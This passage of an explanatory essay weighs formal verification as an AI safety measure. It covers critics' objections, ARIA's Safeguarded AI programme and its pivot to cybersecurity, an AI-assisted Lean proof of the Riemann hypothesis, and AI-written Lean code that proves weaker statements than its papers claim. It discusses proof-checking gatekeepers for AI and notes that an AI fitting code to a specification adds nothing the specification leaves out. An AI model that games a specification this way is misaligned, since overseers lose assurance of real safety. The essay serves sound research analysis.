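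Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data to start from. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a map of the complete brain would take up more than a billion terabytes.

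Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A DNA synthesis machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, so somebody would have to inspect it repeatedly, down to its circuits.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher, makes a similar argument about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that the DNA proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

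Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He said engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones. He also argued that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has working models based on those laws.

The appeal to physics doesn't resolve the objection about biology, because even if the laws of physics are complete, nobody can calculate what a virus will do to a person from the equations for its particles. In the same discussion, another participant pointed out that a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that its messages will never trigger an unknown bug on somebody else's server. The claim about the server depends on every machine the program might contact, not just on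 the program itself.

Omohundro's point about design is more persuasive. When a reader pressed him, he narrowed his claim and said he aimed to protect infrastructure such as software, cryptography and hardware from attack by AI, not to prove that an AI would always behave well. The seL4 kernel and the Little Bird tests show that this narrower aim is realistic, at least for software. It does not address what an AI could do outside the protected systems, which Omohundro acknowledged could be a huge problem.

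Dickson sets too high a standard by asking for precise simulation. The stopping-distance proof needs only a lower limit on braking, not a simulation of the rubber in the robot's tyres. A DNA synthesis machine could likewise have a simple, cautious specification that it make only sequences on an approved list. Engineers could prove that the machine meets it without modelling cells. But this specification replaces "harmful" with "not on the list", much as a score replaced "civilian". The machine would therefore block most new research, and the proof would not show that the listed sequences are harmless.

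### What happened to Britain's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been putting these ideas into practice since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at first. ARIA set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work in places like power grids under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs.

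The plan has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled a competition to fund a team that would build specialised AI for the programme. Ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who has replaced him as director, reports in the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also writes that timely agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

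The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware that people use, including code on millions of Android devices. It dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects, such as one on medicine supply chains, will run to completion. The programme ends in late 2027.

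ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and doesn't say that physical systems were too hard to model. Still, the change moves its programme towards problems whose specifications are easiest to write, an area where the HACMS programme had already succeeded. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

Ammann's plan also treats two of the critics' concerns as open research problems: how an outsider can know that a proof refers to the system in question, and who should decide what counts as an acceptable risk when a specification affects many people.

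### When proofs become cheap

In a 2024 argument with Dickson, Omohundro passed on specialists' prediction that AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. AI has exceeded that prediction. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, dozens of times as long as the seL4 proof.

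The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran it through several independent proof checkers, two of which come with proofs that they cannot accept a false result. This is a good defence against kernel bugs like the one behind the false Collatz disproof.

The communities certified the proof with four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two tests were whether the code compiles and whether the proof is valid. The other two concerned the formal statement: whether it really is the Riemann hypothesis, and whether the 17 million lines prove exactly that statement. People had written the statement well before the proof existed, in a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, and specialists had examined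 it carefully. The statement fits on one line, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* notes.

Without such care, a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Buzzard, as quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). For one famous conjecture, it proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that hurried formalization could do lasting damage to mathematics, even though AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems.

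Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, a robot's specification can mean different things to different people, and whether the robot meets it can depend on physical conditions such as the weather. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the evidence so far supports this. If Dickson's figure for Mars missions is right, even perfect software proofs would leave four-fifths of the risk.

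Proofs that are easy to produce may even make a weak specification more dangerous. IronFleet's developers protected it against repeated requests, although its specification left this out. An AI that writes a program and a proof to fit a specification has no need to add anything the specification leaves out.

AI can also help build the world model, but a proof can't replace evidence that the model is accurate. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that machines learn models of their surroundings that a verifier can analyse, with a measurable error between the detailed model and the simplified one. This would make the assumptions much clearer, but the error would still be measured in conditions the machine had already met, as with the car brake on its test bench. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, adds that accurate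 predictions aren't enough to show that a learned model is safe to use, because errors in sensing, memory or planning can also lead to a dangerous decision.

Now that proofs take less human work, their best use may be to test specifications. When each proof took months, engineers had time to prove only one version of a rule. Now they could prove a car's rule for twenty different braking rates and see how much following distance each requires, or repeat a proof after every software update. They could also ask an AI to search for the worst behaviour that a rule permits. For the ethical governor, the search might return the funeral in the open field. Military lawyers could then say whether the rule should allow that attack, and if they disagree, the engineers don't yet have a specification to prove.
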